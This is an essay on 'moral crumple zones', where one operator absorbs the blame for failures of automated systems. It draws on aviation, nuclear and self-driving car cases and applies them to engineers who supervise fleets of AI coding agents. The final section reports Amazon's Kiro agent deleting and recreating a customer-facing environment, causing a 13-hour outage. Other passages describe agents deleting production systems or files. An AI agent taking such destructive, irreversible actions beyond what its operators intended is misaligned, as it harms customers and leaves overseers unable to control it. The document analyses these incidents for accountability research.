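# Moral crumple zones: when one person answers for a fleet of AI agents

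## What a moral crumple zone is

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* for people such as airline pilots and nuclear plant operators, who work with one automated system at a time. Some employees now work with dozens. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the team behind a programming product called Kiro uses AI agents to plan, write and review code. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says a single engineer there may have as many as 50 agents running at once (Doerrfeld, 2026, *One engineer, 50 agents*). If one of them destroys a customer's data, that engineer is the obvious person to ask. Kam was describing who runs the agents, and running them doesn't by itself make the engineer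 answerable for what they do, but a line in a register or a signature on an approval form is enough to do so.

### The definition and the car

In Elish's definition, a moral crumple zone arises when people attribute responsibility for an action to someone who had only limited control over the automated system that produced it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, the part of the body that folds in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator can similarly end up absorbing the moral and legal force of a failure.

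A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by putting the blame on its human operator. After an accident, people still consider the technology sound and see the operator as the part that failed. Elish adds that this can happen intentionally or unintentionally, so a company can have a moral crumple zone without having planned one.

Operators with limited control still have some, and Elish accepts that the control room staff at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, made the accident worse. Elish objects that the person nearest the failure gets far more of the blame than the designers, managers and regulators who set the conditions of that person's work. Elish does not propose blaming the machine instead, because a machine cannot answer to society in any way that serves justice. The problem is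 that "human error" is generally taken to mean the operator's error and not the designer's.

Elish's article draws on a few well-known accidents and the American press coverage of them, and it is more about public perceptions of fault than legal liability. It can establish that the pattern exists, but not how often it occurs.

### Autopilots in court

The idea grew out of a history of autopilot liability, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), which Elish wrote with Tim Hwang at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Elish posted a first version of the moral crumple zone article a year later, in April 2016. In 1947 a US military aircraft flew from Newfoundland to England under automatic control while most of the crew passed the time with cards and books, and by the 1950s autopilots were standard. Elish and Hwang found that courts fitted autopilots into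 existing law with little disturbance and left the burden of liability with pilots and their airlines, although one would have expected the machines' makers to carry more of it once machines did so much of the flying.

In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot for not engaging the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner flew into a mountain. The plaintiff argued that the crew had knocked an unguarded switch and turned the autopilot off without noticing. The suit against the autopilot's maker, Bendix, failed because Bendix had printed warnings about the part in its equipment manual. The court held that the design did include a guard, though one that warned of careless operation without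 preventing it.

In 1969, Milton Packin contested a New Jersey speeding ticket, arguing that cruise control had been operating the car. The court replied that a motorist who entrusts a car to an automatic device is still driving it. Packin was therefore at fault even though he had used automation, which the pilot in *Klein* was faulted for leaving off.

The aviation cases rest on a federal rule that the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Elish and Hwang read the case law as generally holding the pilot responsible whether they use the autopilot, decline to use it, use it wrongly, or act wrongly because it gave them false information. Autopilots are certified on the assumption that the pilot can meet this responsibility. An autopilot must allow the pilot three seconds after recognising a malfunction to begin correcting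 it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during an approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

Elish and Hwang acknowledge that the record is mixed. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), where a malfunctioning autopilot had thrown a passenger about, an appeal court put the burden on the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. In another case, a federal appeal court upheld a verdict against an aircraft manufacturer because there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned at the moment of disengagement. Such evidence is rare, because crashes destroy it and a fault in an electronic component is harder to demonstrate than a broken cable. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now hardly ever win against autopilot makers.

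Part of their explanation is that pilot error is the most convenient finding for everyone except the pilot. They also predicted that liability for driverless cars would probably shift to the operator, "or rather, overseer", even while advertisements described the car as driving itself. An engineer with fifty agents is an overseer in the same sense.

### Control and knowledge

We need a standard for when someone deserves blame before we can call blame misplaced. Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually given two conditions. The first is control, meaning that the person could have acted differently and that doing so would have changed the outcome. The second is knowledge, meaning that the person knew, or ought to have known, what was happening and what would probably follow. Both are matters of degree. Because the second condition includes what a person ought to have known, it allows us to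 blame a supervisor who could have looked at a warning but didn't bother, but it gives no ground for blaming one who received no warning or had only an hour to review four hundred.

Computers made these conditions harder to meet long before AI agents existed. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable for what software does. So many people work on a system that it is hard to single out one who caused a failure. Developers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. And companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits these barriers for machine learning.

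Philosophers speak of a **responsibility gap** when a harm has occurred but nobody meets the conditions of control and knowledge, so it would not be fair to blame anyone. A moral crumple zone is a bad way of filling such a gap, because it puts too much blame on one person. Elish is explicit that the concept describes how the operator absorbs responsibility once a gap in accountability has opened, not why the gap opens.

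Some writers doubt that the gaps are as wide as they look. In *The accountability vacuum*, an essay on the website AIhub, Medsker and Virmani (2026) consider an agent that deletes a production environment, the live systems a business runs on. People defined the permissions that let it do so, designed its training and authorised its deployment. Calling the agent autonomous hides those decisions. If Medsker and Virmani are right, many apparent gaps are failures to trace a chain of human choices. Blaming the nearest employee, besides being unfair to that employee, then gives everyone a reason to stop tracing those choices.

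A **scapegoat** also takes blame that belongs partly to others, but someone has to choose the scapegoat, and the choice need not involve machinery. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the company removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* treats this as the traditional model of accountability, in which an organisation holds a senior leader personally responsible. Whether or not that was fair, a chief executive has wide powers over how a company builds aircraft. The person in a moral crumple zone has few powers and is close to the failure, in a position the system's design created before anything went wrong. Elish calls the deflection of blame "structural" for this reason, since it needs no malice and would happen to whoever held the job.

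The closest concept is the **liability sponge**, Elish and Hwang's 2015 phrase for an operator who absorbs "in one concentrated place" the legal liability for actions that were spread throughout a system. The moral crumple zone is broader. It includes consequences that don't require a court, such as a newspaper headline, an internal review or a lost career, and it draws attention to the technology that comes out undamaged. The same employee can be both a liability sponge and a moral crumple zone.

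### When blame does not settle on the operator

Elish does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone, and offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This computer-controlled radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician rapidly entered a certain faulty series of commands, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not. The technician would then try again, and the patient received another dose. Although technicians were operating the machine each time, the lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a 1986 *New York Times* headline included the words "Computer Mistake".

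Elish finds several differences, including timing, between the Therac-25 case and the accidents in which operators took the blame. Moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a dramatic and well-publicised event, when little is known and the press wants a cause. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had spent months on the question and had assigned fault to the manufacturer.

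The operators also differed in what they knew and what they could do about it. The Therac-25 technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who complained of pain. The Three Mile Island operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information and authority to fix it. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, had enough information to recover but were, in Elish's view, badly placed to act on it. The technicians were excused because they didn't know about the malfunction, while partial knowledge left the plant operators and pilots open to blame, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who supervises machines.

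The last difference is whether the machine worked as designed. The Therac-25 clearly did not. The automation at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 mostly did, and the accidents resulted from the design itself, along with mechanical faults and human reactions. When investigators can't identify a defect in the automation, the human is the only component left that could have malfunctioned.

These lessons come from three cases and nobody has tested them on a larger set, but they apply fairly directly to fleets of agents. A dashboard or an activity log puts the supervisor in the position of the plant operators, who nominally had the information in front of them, so the supervisor can't plead a lack of information as the technicians could. It is also hard to call an agent defective when it deletes a database using permissions it had. By Elish's criteria, then, a supervisor of agents is more exposed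 to blame than a Therac-25 technician was, at least if the failure is sudden and public.

### Agents and fleets

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, observes its environment, plans its own steps and carries them out by itself through software tools. Boston Consulting Group's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) contrasts agents with the "co-pilot" AI that many firms had been using until then.

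This means the result can differ from the request. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls the difference between what someone asks an agent to do and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Its consequences can include altered data, deleted files and misallocated resources. Agents work fast and across many connected systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone sees it.

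A fleet is a set of agents working at the same time under one person's name. It is hard to say how large fleets usually are. Kam's figure of 50 is an upper limit, and it comes from a manager at a company that sells the product. Laurynas Adomaitis, of the Swedish research institute RISE, describes a colleague, Sverker Janson, who can have seven agents open in parallel windows, and says such numbers are no longer unusual. Adomaitis writes that even with seven, you cannot really see what each agent is doing or how a decision in one window affects the work in another.

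A fleet changes what the person controls. In Doerrfeld's account, Kam's engineers focus on the beginning of the work. They decide what to build, divide the tasks so that agents do not get in each other's way, and write down team conventions, so that each agent can run "with as little interruption as possible". This gives the engineers real control, but only over the plan. An agent that runs without interruption also runs without its engineer's attention, and an eight-hour day divided among fifty agents leaves less than ten minutes for each.

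Kam's team has a partial answer. It borrows Amazon's distinction between "two-way doors", decisions that are easy to reverse, and "one-way doors", which are very hard to undo. The team gives one-way doors more scrutiny. Most proposals for overseeing agents rest on some version of this, since it directs a person's limited attention to actions whose harm could be hard or impossible to undo. It works only if somebody recognises a one-way door before an agent goes through it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, points out that people authorise tasks, agents choose individual operations, and harm appears in the outcome. Each operation can look plausible when the person approves it. A record of forty-seven approvals will clearly show who approved the steps, even if it reveals nothing about where they lead.

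### How a person comes to be named

Organisations that run many agents need to keep track of them. The operations research society INFORMS (2026) advises keeping a live inventory of every agent in use, with its permissions, its access to tools and the ways it can fail. An obvious addition is the name of the person whom company documents call the agent's owner, sponsor or supervisor; "named person" covers all three here. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* reports that speakers on AI governance at the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium, a conference for heads of corporate technology, also called for clear ownership of the decisions in systems built from agents.

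Practice seems to lag behind the advice. Huang reports that only 28 percent of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor, but does not name the survey behind the figure. If the figure is roughly right, many people will be named as sponsors over the next few years as more organisations make this connection.

There is a good case for naming a responsible person. In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a study of more than 1,200 managers, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) found that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the researchers framed the AI as an employee. Individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability that managers attributed to the AI rose by 8. Treating software as a colleague with its own responsibilities evidently makes people less careful, which is a reason to keep responsibility with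 humans. The study is weaker evidence for making one human responsible for everything, because it did not test that arrangement.

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked their international panel of AI experts to respond to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that, of the 29 experts who responded, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to launder responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, and Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management would avoid calling agents autonomous decision makers only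 when the decisions are high-stakes. The opinions of such a small panel, though well informed, provide little evidence about which arrangements work.

In their article on the panel's answers, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe recommend naming "a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and are unlikely to accept an AI agent in that role. Their next recommendation is "Govern the system, not the agent." They want responsibility to extend to the developers who built the agent, the enterprise that deploys it and the people who defined its use, so that someone can be held responsible but responsibility "remains shared".

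SmarterArticles rightly sees a tension between the two recommendations. They are compatible if an inquiry starts with the named person, who can direct it onwards to the developer, the manager who set the staffing and the executive who approved the deployment. They conflict if the inquiry stops at that person, as it might, since a court or a newspaper will look first for a name on a form. The first recommendation is also easier to follow. An organisation with one engineer and fifty agents can do so in an afternoon by writing the same name beside every decision. To follow the second, it has to settle with its suppliers and among its own managers what each of them will answer for.

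## Who was blamed in earlier automation accidents

An inquiry that starts with the person nearest the failure can stop there or go on to the people who set that person's task. Five accidents, from a nuclear plant in 1979 to a Tesla in 2019, include examples of both. For each, we can ask what the operator could see, what they could have changed and how long they had, then compare who was first blamed with who a court or an official investigation finally held responsible.

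### Three Mile Island, 1979

The operators at Three Mile Island had hours to act, but their instruments gave them misleading information. The reactor had two water circuits. Water in the first carried heat away from the core, and water in the second absorbed that heat and turned to steam to drive the turbine. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow in the second circuit. The reactor shut itself down and the emergency pumps started, as the designers had planned. Then a relief valve that had opened to release pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't reach the system because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

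According to Elish, nothing in the control room showed that those valves were closed, and no instrument showed the level of cooling water directly. The operators had to infer it from the level in a separate tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water in the system and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, overriding the automatic protection. The reactor lacked adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

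The operators made a serious mistake in shutting off the pumps, and they made it because their information was wrong. They controlled the pumps but had no say in how the control room displayed the state of the plant or how managers ran its maintenance. The clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Managers had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

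Early coverage of the Three Mile Island accident mostly blamed human error. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story two months later opened with the claim that the operators had turned a minor accident into a major one, and included only at the end that the plant's design had made it especially hard to control. Reporters relied largely on statements from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, at least two of which had an interest in who was blamed.

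The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, was more balanced but not entirely consistent. It found "systemic" problems at the plant, and one of its central recommendations was to design control rooms for human use. But it also wrote in its opening pages that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. That simpler story was still being told twenty years later, when the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. The operators suffered mainly in reputation. The best-known criminal case that followed was against the operating company, Metropolitan Edison, which pleaded guilty in 1984 to a charge about leak tests done before the accident.

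### Air France Flight 447, 2009

The pilots of Flight 447 had far less time to react than the Three Mile Island operators, though they had more of the information they needed. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without airspeed readings, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. The aircraft also switched to Alternate Law, a mode in which the flight computer no longer prevents the pilots from stalling the plane.

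An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and stop producing enough lift. Pilots correct this by lowering the nose. One of the two junior pilots at the controls, probably in a panic, pulled the stick back, which raised the nose. The angle should have been about 3 degrees, and the aircraft would stall at about 10. The angle reached 23 degrees while one pilot pushed forward and the other pulled back. Neither knew what the other was doing, because the sticks on an Airbus don't move together or give feedback that the pilots can feel.

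Elish also notes that when the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Raising the nose again silenced it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people on board died.

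The pilots did act wrongly. Recovering from a stall is basic flying, and for the first minute or so they had enough height to do it easily. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where a pilot mainly monitors the automation, and had little practice flying by hand. Airbus also knew that the pitot tubes on this model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

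In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, traced the crash to the frozen tubes and described several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the aircraft gave them. American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN's story, for example, didn't mention the known problem with the tubes until its second half. Air France and Airbus also blamed pilot error and denied any criminal liability.

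For a long time, the French courts did not hold the companies responsible either. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019. It later went to trial, and in 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved those mistakes caused the crash. The prosecutors had asked for the charges to be dropped, but then appealed the acquittal.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash (The Standard, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this reasoning, a company is still responsible for a crash if its own failures made the pilot's mistake likely.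 Lawyers for the families had argued that both companies knew about the faulty tubes, and that nobody had trained the pilots for such an emergency at high altitude.

"Solely and entirely" goes further than the accident report, which counted the crew's actions among the causes. But the court was trying two companies, not the pilots, who had died. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) quotes Daniele Lamy, who leads the victims' association, as saying that the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots. The court fined each company €225,000, which is a few minutes' earnings for either but was the maximum allowed.

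The conviction may not last, as both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the verdict contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. If the court finds a legal error in the judgment, there could be another full trial. Even if the verdict stands, the pilots will have carried most of the public blame for seventeen years.

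### Überlingen, 2002

Of the five accidents, the mid-air collision over Überlingen most resembles the supervision of a fleet, because one man was directing several aircraft from two workstations. Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both were under the control of the Swiss company Skyguide's centre in Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift there, but one was resting, so Peter Nielsen was working alone. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

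According to the German accident investigation bureau (BFU) in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Zurich had already approved the Boeing's climb to 36,000 feet when the Tupolev's crew called in at the same height. More than four and a half minutes passed before Nielsen told the Tupolev to descend. By then the collision was 43 seconds away, and he could no longer keep the aircraft the required distance apart. Giving the order a minute or two earlier would almost certainly have prevented the accident.

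Nielsen could see both aircraft on radar only when he was looking at the right screen. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from the second workstation, on another radio frequency. Maintenance work that night had put the radar system into a reduced mode, without the visual warning that normally alerts a controller to a possible collision. The telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also out of order, so when controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and repeatedly tried to call Zurich, they couldn't get through.

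Each aircraft also carried a collision avoidance system, which detects nearby traffic and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Seven seconds after Nielsen began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend, this system told them to climb. One of the pilots pointed out the contradiction, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nielsen had no display of the system's advice, so he didn't know he was contradicting it, and he repeated his instruction. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to their right, when it was approaching from the left. The Boeing's pilots followed their own system's instruction and descended too.

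Nielsen's two mistakes were noticing the conflict late and giving the wrong direction. The BFU listed his late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to follow it instead of their collision avoidance system as immediate causes of the accident. It also identified systemic causes. The international rules on collision avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide's management had not made sure every open workstation was staffed at night, and for years it had tolerated one controller working while the other slept.

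Blame first went to the Russian pilots. The day after the collision, PBS News Hour's *Midair Collision Over Germany Kills At Least 71* (2002) reported Swiss controllers as saying that the pilots had been slow to obey orders to descend. The BFU's timeline does not support this. The Tupolev's crew began to descend before Nielsen had finished speaking, and their error was to keep descending after the collision avoidance system's instruction to climb.

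In February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, who had lost his wife and two children on the Tupolev, went to Nielsen's home near Zurich and stabbed him to death. The BFU published its investigation report three months later. Skyguide was the most widely criticised party, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended prison sentences.

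Nielsen could have redirected either aircraft with one instruction, but he had neither a colleague at the other screen nor a working alarm to tell him which aircraft needed his attention. Someone who can stop any of fifty AI agents with a keystroke is in much the same position if they have no good way of knowing which one to stop.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

The operator's misconduct is much clearer in the Uber case. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

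The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

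The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking because it worried that the car would react violently to false alarms, and the car did not alert Vasquez during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then, the software would not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only when that would prevent a collision, not when it would only make one less severe.

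Uber switched off the modified Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly to keep the two sets of radar from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with twenty variations in how Herzberg moved, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its standard system avoided hitting her in seventeen and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

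Vasquez could still have prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB found that the street was well enough lit, that nothing blocked her view, and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But while the car was moving on public roads, she had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 percent of the time, once for 26.5 seconds straight. A television show was streaming on her account for the entire trip, and she looked up about one second before the impact.

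She first told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data ruled that out. At her sentencing, her lawyers said she had been reading messages on a work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. In both accounts she was looking away from the road, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone while driving.

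Even so, Uber had good reason to expect that its operators would stop paying attention. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of **automation complacency**, in which people become less watchful when a system they monitor rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and it fired nine and retrained the other nine. Uber filmed every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

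Uber had also removed the colleague who might have noticed. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

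According to Elish, the Tempe police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault and that Vasquez, the backup driver, could face charges. In March 2019, the county attorney handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

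The NTSB does not assign blame, and its reports aren't admissible in civil damages cases, but it does state a "probable cause". The first sentence of its finding here mentions only the operator's failure to watch the road, so someone who reads no further could conclude that the operator alone caused the crash. The NTSB also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

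Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. The article asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to react instantly. That is a fair question about operators in general, but it doesn't help Vasquez much, because the NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds was for a driver watching the road. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

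Vasquez neglected a simple and important duty, so it would be wrong to say she was blamed for a failure she couldn't have prevented. Elish's idea fits the way responsibility was divided better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct. The people who removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and left the recordings unwatched also contributed to Herzberg's death, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

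### Benavides v. Tesla, 2025

A year after Herzberg's death, another driver looked away from the road while his car was partly driving itself, and this time a jury decided what percentage of the blame belonged to the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

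Unlike the other operators, McGee was a customer who had bought the automation, with no employer to train him or set his hours. He could have seen the intersection by looking up, and he could have braked at any time. Tesla argued at the trial that he was solely to blame and that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The case against Tesla was that it had sold a system drivers could misuse in this way, while encouraging them to trust it too much.

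In August 2025 the jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports an award of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Most of the money was therefore meant to punish Tesla, so the size of the award is a poor guide to how the jury divided the fault. Elish and Hwang had predicted that liability for driverless cars would shift to the overseer, and the jury did assign most of the fault to the driver, although the large award was against Tesla.

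Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, where the case was still pending in August 2026. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups argue that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court agrees with the business groups about safety features, it will be harder to hold manufacturers responsible for mistakes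 that their designs make likely.

### Comparing the cases

In all five cases some of the early blame fell on people at the controls, although at Überlingen it fell on the pilots before it reached the controller. Courts later convicted companies over Flight 447 and managers over Überlingen, a jury divided the fault in the Tesla case, and in Tempe the driver remained the only person convicted. Responsibility often falls first on the operator, but it does not always stay there, and moving it can take years. The Überlingen convictions came five years after the collision and the Flight 447 convictions seventeen years after the crash, when the operators concerned were dead.

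The operators were also at fault to very different degrees. Those at Three Mile Island acted on false information. The pilots of Flight 447 had most of the information they needed but did the opposite of what they should have, in a cockpit that made the right action seem wrong. Nielsen overlooked something because he was doing two people's work. Vasquez and McGee weren't watching the road. Of these operators, only Vasquez has a criminal conviction for the accident, and she had broken an explicit rule. That is some evidence that courts treat operators who fail at a nearly impossible task differently from those who neglect one they could have done.

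Safety researchers would put less weight on this distinction. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many disasters happen when every part of a system is working as intended, and that we should generally assume operators acted in good faith on the information they had. They see a similar mistake in some current AI safety work, which shifts responsibility to front-line developers and users. Their approach is sensible for preventing accidents, because a company can restore a second operator more easily than it can make one person permanently attentive. It is less helpful for judging Vasquez, who knew she was supposed to be watching the road.

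We can't estimate from these five cases how often operators take blame that belongs to others. The cases are well known partly because people died and the responsibility was disputed. An accident is much less likely to become a standard example if everyone immediately blamed the manufacturer, or if the operator was plainly at fault and nobody objected. Accidents that an operator prevented are hardly ever recorded. According to Uber's records, in the eighteen months or so before Herzberg's death, its test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but few people have heard of any of them. In 33 of the 37, another vehicle had hit the Uber. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a complete set of accidents of one kind, with an assessment of how much control each operator had and who was blamed.

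The cases have other limits. They come from several legal systems and span four decades. All of them involve physical machines, and all except Three Mile Island involve immediate deaths. Only Nielsen was supervising several machines at once. The table gives the answers for each case.

| Case | What the operator could see | What they could change | Time available | Blamed first | Held responsible in the end |
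|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No direct reading of the cooling water level, and a full tank that misled them | The pumps, but not the instruments or the maintenance | More than 16 hours | The operators | Both the operators and the plant's wider failings, according to the presidential commission |
| Flight 447, 2009 | Unreliable airspeed and a stall warning that stopped and restarted | The aircraft's flight, by hand | 4 minutes 20 seconds | The pilots | Air France and Airbus, who said they would appeal |
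| Überlingen, 2002 | Both aircraft on radar, but on one of two workstations and without the visual collision warning | The height and course of either aircraft | Over 4½ minutes before his instruction, 43 seconds after it | The Tupolev's pilots | Four Skyguide employees, including three managers |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | A lit road and a clear view, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Steering and brakes | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive driver | The safety driver | The safety driver; prosecutors did not charge Uber |
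| Benavides v. Tesla (crash in 2019) | The road ahead, if he looked up | Steering and brakes | The approach to the intersection | The driver | The driver (67%) and Tesla (33%), with Tesla's appeal pending in August 2026 |

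## Who is blamed when AI agents fail

Official investigators reconstructed the Überlingen collision and the Tempe crash second by second, so we can judge what Nielsen and Vasquez could have done. Nobody has published anything comparable about the AI agent that reportedly took down an Amazon Web Services system in December 2025. Amazon published a rebuttal to the account anonymous employees gave the *Financial Times*, and the two sides disagree about whether the agent or the engineer was at fault.

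### The Kiro outage

The agent was Kiro, the programming product that Kathy Kam's engineers build. Amazon launched it in July 2025, uses it internally and sells it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software and settings the system ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

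According to the same report, Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever was operating them, so Kiro had the engineer's permissions. The engineer also didn't need a colleague's approval before Kiro carried out its plan, although Amazon would normally have required it. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* says that two people usually have to approve Kiro's changes, while The Decoder mentions a second person's approval. These may be the same rule, with the engineer counting as the first approver.

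A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Staff also described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing which division was involved.

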